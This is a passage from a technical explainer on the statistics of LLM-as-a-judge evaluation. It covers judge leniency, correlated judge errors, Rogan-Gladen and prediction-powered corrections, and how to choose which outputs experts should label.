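Overall accuracy was misleading because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. Given 925 valid and 75 invalid comments, a judge with a sensitivity of exactly 0.96 and a specificity of exactly 0.25 would accept 888 of the valid ones and reject about 19 of the invalid ones. Its accuracy would be nearly 91%, lower than the 92.5% it would get by accepting every comment. Its rejections would also be of little use, since 37 of the 56 comments it rejected would be valid.

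Choosing a judge by accuracy would make matters worse because it would favor the lenient judge over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which better distinguishes valid comments from invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity of the 14 judges, at 53.5%, and the lowest sensitivity, at 83.8%. On the same 1,000 comments, it would be right about 815 times, fewer than the lenient judge, but its Youden's J is 0.37, compared with 0.21 for the lenient judge.

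These judges date from 2025 or earlier and all did the same task. More recent judges show a similar tendency on cultural errors. For *JuICE*, 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh helped annotate 1,050 AI-written stories, ideas and pieces of advice. Two LLM judges also flagged possible errors, and an error entered the dataset only if every human who checked it agreed. The dataset contains 7,470 marked passages.

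Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the ten models tested at finding these passages. It found 55% of them, and 46% of the passages it flagged were confirmed errors. Combining the two figures gives an F1 score of 0.51, where 1 is perfect. The 55% is somewhat too high, because an LLM had already found some of the errors. No model caught more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted. The 46% may be a little too low, because the strict agreement rule excluded errors that only some readers would recognise.

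The models also tended to find different errors than people did. Of the errors people found, 46.5% were what the benchmark calls "thick", meaning they depended on connotation, tone or missing context. The share was 39.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.0% for GPT-5.1.

Not every judge is too lenient. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested recent judges on seven sets of human ratings, covering learners' essays, dialogues and long answers. On six of the seven, every LLM judge gave lower scores on average than the human raters. One possible cause is a rating convention that the rubric didn't state. For example, raters who read many essays by language learners may share an idea of what a typical one deserves. Evaluators need labels to tell whether a judge is too lenient or too harsh, because assuming leniency and raising the pass mark would have made these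 judges worse.

### Preference for their own output

Shared ignorance is a particular problem when a model judges its own answers, because the judge misses the errors that the model tends to make. For example, if the model has learned the wrong deadline for an appeal, it will give that deadline as the candidate and accept it as the judge.

Krumdick and colleagues found that judges, on average, accepted more wrong answers from themselves than from other models, whichever kind of reference they had. The gap was especially large when judges had no reference or used their own answer as the reference. Expert-written references narrowed the gap, as one would expect if it arose partly because judges make the same mistakes when grading as when answering. The gap didn't close completely, so judges may also favour text that resembles their own.

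This bias is awkward for an evaluator who wants to know whether a new model can replace an expert, because it favours the model in that comparison. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on real work tasks at Epoch AI and found that none met its standard for employees. A model grading its own work on such tasks might miss the shortfall. Using a judge from another company avoids the most direct form of the problem, but models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

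### Why adding judges helps so little

If judges made independent errors, a majority vote would quickly become very accurate as more judges were added. In practice, how much a vote helps depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

Write $e_j = 1$ if judge $j$ is wrong about an output and $e_j = 0$ if it is right. Suppose that every judge's errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that every pair of judges has the same error correlation $\varphi$. The average error of $k$ judges then has variance

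$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\varphi\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\varphi\right].$$

For $n$ independent judges the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be as informative as the panel:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}.$$

With no correlation, this is simply $k$. With perfect correlation it is 1, however large the panel.

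Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlated among nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs that had each been labelled by 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, effective votes. At that correlation, five judges would be worth 1.95 votes and twenty 2.37. No panel of any size could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

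The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

The best single judge, at 71.8%, was almost as accurate as the panel and beat it on two other datasets. But an evaluator needs labels to know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged about 67.5%, so the panel gained 4 to 5 points over a judge picked at random. A small panel is a reasonable precaution when no labels exist, as long as nobody treats agreement among its judges as proof that they are right.

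Kohli treated the majority view among the 100 people as the correct answer, but those people often disagreed. Some of the models' shared "errors" may therefore be defensible minority readings. Even so, the panel also had two to two and a half effective votes on the other datasets, including one where judges chose the better of two responses.

Rao and Callison-Burch found shared errors in newer and more varied systems. They compared LLM judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no explanation. When the decision model Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The figures for the other decision model were 86.5% and 48%. Larger models from the same vendors also repeated the errors.

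None of these experiments compared familiar subjects with unfamiliar ones. But a professional norm that appears in almost no public text is probably missing from every model's training data, in which case a panel would be no more likely than a single judge to notice its absence.

Changing the voting rule can help somewhat. A majority vote among the 14 judges in the programming study caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. When Jain and colleagues instead rejected any comment that at least four judges had rejected, they still caught only 30.9%, while accepting 95.5% of the valid ones. This rule acts on objections that a majority vote would override, but the team needed expert labels to choose that threshold.

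### Screening judges without expert labels

Experts in a specialised field may have time to check only one or two judges. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose narrowing the choice of judges before asking the experts. Their example is an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Five judges, three running on local computers and two commercial services, scored the coach's feedback on seven measures across 200 practice scenarios.

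The procedure has six stages. In the first five, the evaluator defines what to measure, checks the judges' raw scores for faults, compares the local judges with the commercial ones, looks for bias towards a judge's own model family, and tests whether the choice of coach depends on the choice of judge. In the sixth, which the team proposed but did not carry out, experts grade the responses independently.

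The early checks are worth doing because they catch obvious failures without an expert, such as a judge leaving scores blank or giving every response the same score. The audit also found that some of the coach's responses were cut off, which was not visible from the raw scores.

Disagreement between judges puts a minimum on their combined error rate. Suppose two judges give opposite pass/fail verdicts on a share $d$ of outputs. One of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least $d$. If they disagree on 30% of outputs, at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more. The same reasoning applies to one judge that changes its verdict when run again. Agreement does not guarantee low error rates, because two judges can be wrong about the same outputs. DeShong and colleagues make this point themselves, and say that only independent expert grading can show whether a judge's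 scores track expert judgement.

Another weakness is that passing the comparison with commercial judges doesn't show that a local judge is equivalent to them. A local judge passes on a measure if its agreement with the commercial judges is not detectably different from their agreement with each other. Two local judges passed on six of the seven measures. But using fewer scenarios would widen the confidence intervals and make the test easier to pass.

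If a judge scores a coach from its own model family half a point above a rival coach, the judge may be biased or the coach may be better. To test for family bias, the evaluator compares that gap with the one a control judge from another family gives the same two coaches. A significantly larger gap from the first judge suggests favouritism. No judge in the study met this criterion. However, the test can't detect a bias that both judges share, such as giving higher scores to text that reads as if an LLM wrote it.

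An evaluator can also test a judge on inputs that are almost certainly wrong. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) used judges to decide whether a set of documents contained the answer to a question, and tested them by pairing 858 questions with documents retrieved for a different conversation. Two larger judges accepted 0% and 4.1% of these mismatched sets, while four small judges accepted between 6.8% and 30.7%. A majority vote among the small judges still accepted 6.5%. This test needs no expert and quickly identifies judges that accept irrelevant documents. It doesn't show how a judge handles documents that are on topic but don't answer the question, which is usually closer to the mistakes judges make in an unfamiliar subject.

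Screening out judges that disagree with the others can remove one that is correct. In the dental study, one commercial judge flagged hallucinations (invented content) that no other judge reported. These flags may be false alarms, or they may be correct and depend on a clinical fact missing from the other judges' training, in which case a rule that favours agreement would penalise the more accurate judge. A dental hygienist could find out which by reading the flagged responses.

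## Correcting a judge's scores with a small expert sample

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the judge's average score, even if the mistakes are frequent. The correction estimates a candidate system's true accuracy, with an interval that allows for the limited number of expert labels, but it doesn't show which verdicts are wrong.

### Why the accepted share is biased

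Write $\theta$ for the candidate system's true accuracy, and Se and Sp for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge accepts correct outputs at the rate Se and incorrect ones at the rate 1 − Sp, so the share of outputs it accepts is

$$p = \theta\,\text{Se} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{Sp}) = (1-\text{Sp}) + J\theta.$$

For the judge in the 200-answer example (Se = 0.95, Sp = 0.60, J = 0.55), the accepted share is 0.40 + 0.55$\theta$. The judge accepts 84% of the answers from a system that is right 80% of the time, and 62% from one that is right 40% of the time. Lee and colleagues show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the bias changes direction as accuracy rises. For this judge, the two kinds of mistake cancel at an accuracy of 0.40/0.45, or about 89%. The accepted share is too high for systems below that point and too low for systems above it.

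The accepted share also understates differences between systems. If two systems differ by 10 points in true accuracy and the judge has the same error rates for both, their accepted shares differ by only 5.5 points. If the judge's error rates differ between the systems, the accepted shares can differ even when the systems are equally accurate.

Many researchers report that their LLM judge agrees closely with human raters, then run significance tests on its raw scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that this produces too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that when a judge has little random error, even a slight bias towards one system looks statistically significant. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, the researchers combined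 several judges, kept a separate validation set and had two people rate a random subset. The judge reached "substantial agreement", but the test still gave a highly significant false positive.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation above for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{J}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Suppose the judge from the example accepts 70% of the answers from a new candidate system. The corrected accuracy is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55, or about 54.5%, so the raw figure is more than 15 points too high.

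The formula divides by J because the accepted share rises by J points for each point that true accuracy rises. This division magnifies any error in the accepted share, by a factor of about 1.8 for this judge and 10 for a judge with a J of 0.1. When J is 0, the formula gives no answer because the verdicts carry no information about accuracy.

The correction can produce impossible figures. If the judge accepted 35% of a system's answers, the formula would give an accuracy of about −9%, since a judge that passes 40% of wrong answers should accept at least 40% overall. A negative result means that the sample was unlucky or the judge's error rates have changed. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of systems that recommend items from a catalogue, reports such results for the MovieLens catalogue. The specificity estimate there was based on three labels, and three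 of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

### How wide the interval is

The corrected figure depends on three estimates: the accepted share from $n$ judge verdicts, specificity from $m_0$ incorrect labelled outputs, and sensitivity from $m_1$ correct ones. Its variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}\right].$$

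With 1,000 judge verdicts on the new system's answers, the 95% interval around 54.5% is about plus or minus 14 points. Unlimited verdicts would narrow it only to plus or minus 13 points, because more verdicts reduce only the first of the three terms (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026). The 40 incorrect answers account for 93% of the remaining variance.

Lee and colleagues adjust this interval for small samples. They add one success and one failure to the counts behind each of the judge's two rates, so that specificity becomes 25/42 instead of 24/40, and then shift the centre slightly. With unlimited verdicts, their interval for the new system runs from about 40% to 66%. In their simulations with 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, at nearly every level of accuracy they tried, the usual interval around the raw share almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval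 contained it about 95% of the time.

The same formula shows which labels would help most. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between incorrect and correct outputs:

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{Sp}}{1-\text{Se}}}.$$

For the new system this ratio is about 1.2, or roughly 110 incorrect and 90 correct answers out of 200. That split would narrow the interval from plus or minus 13 points to about 9, and an even split would narrow it almost as much. The rule assumes both rates are close to 1. Minimising the variance directly gives 130 and 70, which narrows the interval by only about 0.2 points more. Since the rule depends on the judge's error rates, Lee and colleagues suggest first estimating them from a pilot sample of about ten outputs of each kind.

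Experts can't tell which outputs are incorrect until they have labelled them. If 20% of a system's answers are wrong, finding 110 wrong ones takes about 550 labels. The rule is therefore most useful when the evaluator can get incorrect outputs without much labelling, for example from a benchmark with known answers. Searching for them only among the outputs that the judge rejected would make specificity appear to be 100%, whatever its true value, because the judge has caught every wrong answer in that group.

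An evaluator could instead use the labels on the new system's answers, without a judge. Labelling 200 randomly chosen answers would give an interval of about plus or minus 7 points, roughly half as wide as the corrected one. When a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction beats direct labelling only if J is above about 0.71, and only for systems of middling accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested seven recent judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. When a judge is not good enough, the main advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that it can reuse labels the evaluator already has.

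### Prediction-powered inference

If experts can label a random sample of the outputs being graded, prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a more efficient method. It uses the sample to measure how far the judge's average is off, and subtracts that amount. In the 200-answer example, the judge accepts 84% and the experts 80%, so the judge's average is 4 points too high. If the judge accepts 86% of many further answers from the same system, PPI estimates that 82% of them are correct.

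This works well with a good judge, but a poor judge can make the estimate less precise than the labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by adding a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{new}} - \hat{p}_{\text{labelled}}).$$

$\bar{Y}$ is the accuracy according to the experts' labels, and the two $\hat{p}$ terms are the shares of unlabelled and labelled answers that the judge accepts. The judge's acceptance rate is 2 points higher for the unlabelled answers, which suggests they are slightly better than the labelled ones. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much of that difference to add to $\bar{Y}$. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate doesn't use the judge's scores, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the ordinary PPI estimate.

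When there are many unlabelled outputs, the weight that gives the smallest variance is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)\,J}{p(1-p)},$$

which is about 0.65 in the example. As J approaches 0, so does the weight, and the method falls back on the experts' labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the Rogan-Gladen correction has the same form, with a weight of 1/J. As the judge gets worse, that weight grows without limit.

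The table shows each method applied to the same 200 labels, with the judge accepting 86% of the unlabelled answers. The margins assume unlimited judge verdicts and a true accuracy of about 80%.

| Method | Weight $\lambda$ | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 0 | 80.0% | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++ | 0.65 | 81.3% | ±4.4 points |
| PPI | 1 | 82.0% | ±4.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.82 | 83.6% | ±7.4 points |

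This ranking holds beyond the example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples when the labeled outputs are a random sample of all outputs. They also proved that, for pass/fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be without further assumptions.

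The gain from PPI++ depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the experts' labels. With unlimited verdicts, $m$ labels give as precise an estimate as $m/(1-\rho^2)$ labels without a judge. In the example $\rho^2$ is 0.36, so the 200 labels are equivalent to about 313. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo recommends using a judge if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and discarding it if $\rho^2$ is below 0.2. The judge in the example falls just short of the 0.4 threshold.

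All of these formulas are approximations that need a reasonable number of labels. The evaluator has to estimate the weight $\lambda$ from the same small sample, and the estimate can be badly off when there are few labels. Arawjo's software adjusts the weight towards a more stable value and does not calculate anything from fewer than 15 labels.

PPI also works without change for numeric scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5, while Rogan-Gladen needs a table of how often the judge gives each grade for each true grade. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six possible grades, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", and a judge that favoured the middle grades. The raw scores put about 312 papers in "weak accept", although only 250 belonged there. With 200 labels, the corrected count was about 265, but the correction raised the standard error from 2 papers to 12.

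### Stable error rates or fresh labels

Rogan-Gladen assumes that the judge's acceptance rates for correct outputs and for incorrect outputs are each the same in the calibration set and in the new outputs. The share of correct outputs may differ between the two sets, but mistakes must be about as easy to spot in both. PPI++ makes no assumption about the judge's error rates, but the labelled outputs must be a random sample of those being graded.

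Suppose the new system is right 54.5% of the time and the judge's error rates haven't changed. Rogan-Gladen would recover the 54.5% from the old labels. PPI would subtract the old 4-point bias from the judge's score of 70% and give 66%, and PPI++ would give about 71%. Both estimates are too high because they use labels from an 80%-accurate system as if they came from a sample of the new system's answers.

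Suppose the new answers concern a subject the judge knows less well, and its specificity falls from 0.60 to 0.40. If half of the answers are correct, the judge accepts 77.5% of them, and the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old rates estimates accuracy at 68%. The accepted share doesn't reveal this 18-point error, and the interval doesn't allow for it. Candidate text designed to exploit the judge's errors would have the same effect.

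A random sample of new expert labels from the unfamiliar subject avoids the problem, because PPI++ can use it to measure the judge's bias on those answers, however much the judge's specificity has fallen. The evaluator should therefore use PPI++ whenever experts can label even a modest sample of the new outputs. When they can't, the evaluator can use Rogan-Gladen, but needs a reason to believe that the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

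### Reusing one calibration set for several systems

Stable error rates are especially tempting to assume when comparing candidate systems. An evaluator may have labels for the current system and want to compare it with a new one without paying experts again. Applying the same sensitivity and specificity to both systems, A and B, makes most of the formula cancel:

$$\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B = \frac{\hat{p}_A - \hat{p}_B}{J}.$$

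The correction divides the raw difference by J. For any judge better than chance, this makes the difference larger without changing its sign. If the wrong system has the higher raw score, the correction therefore increases its lead.

Fiedler worked out the error that this shortcut causes. If the labels come from system B, the estimate for system A is off by

$$\frac{\theta_A\,(\text{Se}_A - \text{Se}_B) - (1-\theta_A)(\text{Sp}_A - \text{Sp}_B)}{J_B}.$$

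Labelling more of B's outputs doesn't reduce this error. Fiedler proposes trusting a comparison only after checking that J is high enough for each system and that the difference in J between the systems, $\Delta J$, is close to zero.

In Fiedler's simulations, system B was truly 5 points better than system A, and the judge had a J of 0.3 for A. As the judge's J for B rose, the error from using one calibration set for both systems grew steadily. With a $\Delta J$ of 0.3, the corrected difference was further from the truth on average than the raw difference, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each system stayed comparatively accurate.

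Fiedler then tried real models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key stood in for expert labels. The candidates were two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each judge saw a candidate's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions served as the calibration set. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in biology, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The true lead was 4.8 points.

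| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels for Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels for both | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, labels for both | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

The raw scores already favored the wrong model, and the shared correction roughly doubled or tripled its false lead. Mistral Large had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. When Fiedler applied Qwen's rates to Gemma, the formula treated Gemma's rejected correct answers as mistakes and put Gemma's accuracy at 24% instead of the true 77%. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, since a model can choose the right option after poor reasoning, but they counted as judge errors because the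 answer key checks only the final choice.

The two checks would have given a warning. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference clearly excluded zero. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections avoided a confident wrong answer, but their intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ found the right winner but overestimated its lead. PPI++ relies mostly on the labels when J is this low, so the overestimate may have arisen because the labelled third contained questions that suited Gemma. PPI++ overestimated the lead by a similar amount with both judges, which fits this explanation.

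However, the shared correction can pass the checks and still be wrong. In mathematics, the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, and the interval for $\Delta J$ included zero. The shared correction with Mistral Large still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels put Gemma less than a point behind, with an interval that included the true difference.

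$\Delta J$ can also miss changes that offset each other. If sensitivity rises by 10 points and specificity falls by 10, J stays the same, but the judge has become more lenient. Something similar happened in engineering, where Mistral Large's specificity was 0.64 for Gemma and 0.80 for Qwen, while its sensitivity was slightly higher for Gemma. The interval for $\Delta J$ included zero, but the shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. Evaluators should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

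These checks need labeled answers from both systems, so sharing saves no labeling at first. It saves labeling later if the judge's error rates prove stable across a group of systems and the evaluator reuses them for further tests of those systems. A new system with a different style of answer would need its own check.

### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

Fresh labels from every system can be expensive, so it matters how many of them a judge can replace. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit that applies under these conditions:

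- The experts' labels and the judge's verdicts are both pass or fail.
- The labelled outputs are a random sample of those being graded.
- The method of correction is unbiased.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the candidate system is right.

Under these conditions, the judge can at most halve the number of labels an evaluator needs. An evaluator who would need 1,000 labels without the judge still needs at least 500, however many outputs the judge grades. The last condition holds when the judge is no better at grading than the candidate is at its task, which is likely when the candidate is a newer and stronger model than the judge.

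In their proof, Dorner and colleagues first show that no unbiased method can beat PPI++ with the best weight, so a judge can multiply the value of the labels by at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$. They then show that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half under the last condition.

An example shows where the one half comes from. Suppose a candidate gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct, and the judge agrees with the experts on exactly 900. The judge has then made 100 mistakes, as many as the candidate. At best, it rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones, so only half of its rejections are right. In this case $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8 labels without a judge. That figure approaches 2 as the candidate and the judge both approach perfection. At worst, the judge accepts every answer, including the 100 wrong ones. It still agrees with the experts 90% of the time but adds nothing to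 the value of the labels.

The limit can be even tighter when a judge answers each question itself and accepts only matching answers. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, and a candidate gets right every question the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes. Among several such candidates, the best would receive the lowest score, and each expert label used with the judge's scores would be worth at most 1.125 expert labels used alone.

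In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench with models from 2023 and 2024, the gain stayed below two in almost every case, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the candidate. It exceeded two when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The theorem also doesn't cover the judge in the 200-answer example, which agrees with the experts on 88% of answers while the candidate is right on only 80%, but the gain there is still only about 1.6.

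A larger saving requires a judge that makes far fewer mistakes than the candidate. If the judge makes at least $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the candidate, the saving is at most a factor of $2/\varepsilon$, so a tenfold saving is possible only if the judge errs at most a fifth as often. A judge can be this accurate when checking is much easier than doing the task, for example because it has a reliable reference answer. The theorem also assumes that evaluators choose which outputs to label at random, and a more careful choice can sometimes save more.

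### Adding bounds on the judge's errors

The theorem covers only unbiased methods, but an evaluator may accept a small bias to get a more precise estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this by limiting the error rates the judge is allowed to have.

They start from maximum likelihood, which finds the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed counts most probable. For the 200-answer example, with $A$ further answers accepted and $R$ rejected, it maximises

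$$\begin{aligned} &152\log(\theta\,\text{Se}) + 8\log\big(\theta(1-\text{Se})\big) + 16\log\big((1-\theta)(1-\text{Sp})\big) \\ &\quad + 24\log\big((1-\theta)\,\text{Sp}\big) + A\log p + R\log(1-p). \end{aligned}$$

The first four terms come from the labelled answers and the last two from the unlabelled ones. This method is as precise as PPI++ when there are many labels, but with few it may give implausible estimates of the judge's error rates. Constrained maximum likelihood prevents this by restricting each rate to a chosen range.

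Shen and colleagues use the labelled data to calculate a 75% credible interval for each rate. Given the labels and a neutral starting assumption, this range contains the rate with 75% probability. For the example's specificity, the range is roughly 0.51 to 0.68, and it narrows as labels accumulate.

On toxic comments and on chatbot answers that might be unsafe, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly as much as adding 10% more labels would. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest. The theory is less complete than the experiments because it covers only fixed values for the judge's rates and doesn't account for using the same labels twice.

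The method also accepts bounds from outside, such as a judge's published error rates on another dataset. If those bounds are wrong, they create a bias that more data won't remove. Suppose an evaluator fixes the example judge's specificity at 0.70 when it is really 0.60, and has no labels for the new system. The judge's 70% acceptance rate then gives an estimated accuracy of 61.5% instead of 54.5%, and collecting more verdicts would narrow the interval around 61.5% without correcting the error.

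Slightly wrong bounds can still help when there are few labels, because the gain in precision may outweigh the bias. More data reduces the random error but not the bias, so the unconstrained method eventually does better. An error in the assumed sensitivity matters most when the candidate system is usually right. At 80% accuracy, it causes four times as much bias as an equal error in specificity.

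Bounds that come from outside the expert sample are riskiest in an unfamiliar subject. A judge whose specificity was between 0.70 and 0.90 on general questions may catch far fewer mistakes in a specialised field, but a lower limit of 0.70 would keep the estimate from falling below that value. If the estimate of either rate lands on a bound, the evaluator should widen the range and check whether the corrected accuracy changes.

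## Choosing which outputs the experts should label

An evaluator may want expert labels to estimate how often the judge is wrong, to find out what kinds of mistakes it makes, or to correct individual verdicts before anyone relies on them. Each purpose requires labels on different outputs, and labels collected for one purpose can be badly misleading when used for another.

Suppose a judge has graded 1,000 answers and stated its confidence in each verdict. Its confidence was low for 200 verdicts, of which 30% are wrong, and high for the other 800, of which 5% are wrong. That makes 60 low-confidence errors and 40 high-confidence errors, so the true error rate is 10%. The experts have time to label 100 answers. The table shows what they would find on average.

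| Labels on doubtful / confident verdicts | Errors found | Raw error rate | Weighted estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, about 20 / 80 | 10 | 10% | 10% | ±5.9 points |
| 100 / 0 | 30 | 30% | impossible | |
| 60 / 40 | 20 | 20% | 10% | ±5.9 points |
| 38 / 62 | 14.5 | 14.5% | 10% | ±5.2 points |

Labelling only the doubtful outputs works best for correcting verdicts, because 100 labels fix 30 mistakes where a random sample of 100 would fix 10. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to pairwise comparisons by sending the uncertain ones to human reviewers first. But an evaluator who reported the 30% error rate among doubtful verdicts as the judge's overall error rate would overstate it threefold.

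Doubtful verdicts also supply the most examples of failures, but these examples include none of the 40 confident errors. Those errors may have a different cause, such as a professional rule the judge has never encountered, which labeling more doubtful verdicts would not reveal.

### Selection probabilities and inverse weighting

Random sampling gives every output the same chance of being labelled. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the outputs into groups, called strata, and draws a chosen number at random from each. Uncertainty-driven sampling gives an output a higher chance of being labelled when the judge's verdict seems less certain. The evaluator can still produce an unbiased estimate from unequal chances, as long as the chances are known and none is zero.

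The repair is to weight each labelled output by the inverse of its selection probability. In the 60 / 40 design, a doubtful verdict has a 60/200 = 0.3 chance of selection and a confident one has a 40/800 = 0.05 chance. The experts find about 18 errors among the doubtful verdicts and 2 among the confident ones. Each doubtful error stands for 1/0.3 errors in the full set and each confident error for 1/0.05, so the estimated total is

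$$\frac{18}{0.3} + \frac{2}{0.05} = 60 + 40 = 100,$$

or 10% of the 1,000 verdicts. This design finds twice as many errors as a random sample and estimates the error rate just as precisely. When the experts label only doubtful verdicts, the confident ones have no chance of selection, and no weight can make up for that.

Giving confident verdicts a very small chance of being labeled is nearly as bad as giving them none. Suppose the experts label 98 doubtful verdicts and 2 confident ones, so that each confident label stands for 400 verdicts. About nine times in ten, both confident verdicts are right and the estimated error rate is about 6%. If one of them is wrong, the estimate jumps to about 46%. The estimates would average 10%, the true rate, over many repetitions, but an evaluator has only one estimate to work with.

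The evaluator therefore has to have experts label a reasonably large random sample of confident verdicts. If 5% of confident verdicts are wrong, the experts need to label 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If 1% are wrong, they need to label 299.

### How much uncertainty-driven sampling gains

Zrnic and Candès developed uncertainty-driven sampling for estimating averages in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024). Write $f_i$ for the judge's verdict on output $i$, $y_i$ for the expert's label, and $\pi_i$ for the chance of labelling that output. Let $\xi_i$ be 1 if the expert labels it and 0 otherwise. The estimate of the candidate system's accuracy over $N$ outputs is

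$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - f_i)\right].$$

The estimate uses the judge's verdict on every output and adds a weighted correction for each one the experts label. If every output is equally likely to be chosen for labeling, this is the ordinary PPI estimate.

The variance is lowest when $\pi_i$ is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on the output. For pass/fail verdicts, that is the square root of the chance that the judge is wrong. In the example, doubtful verdicts are wrong six times as often as confident ones, so they should have about 2.4 times the chance of selection. This gives the 38 / 62 split, and most labels still go to confident verdicts. The gain is modest, since a random sample would need about 127 labels to match the precision of this split.

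Even that gain requires good estimates of where the judge errs. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show that poor ones can make the results worse than random sampling. If a model claims near-certainty about an answer it has got wrong, the answer gets a tiny selection probability and, if selected, an enormous weight. Their remedy mixes the uncertainty-driven chances with a uniform chance $\pi^{\text{unif}}$:

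$$\pi_i^{(\rho)} \propto \pi_i^{\,1-\rho}\,(\pi^{\text{unif}})^{\rho}.$$

When $\rho$ is 0, the original selection probabilities are unchanged, and when it is 1, sampling is uniform. The evaluator chooses $\rho$ using an initial batch of labels, allowing for the possibility that the batch misrepresents the errors. On three text-labelling tasks, with GPT-4o's stated confidence guiding the sampling, this mixture was almost never worse than uniform sampling and sometimes clearly better. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) also mixes in uniform sampling, so that any output could be selected.

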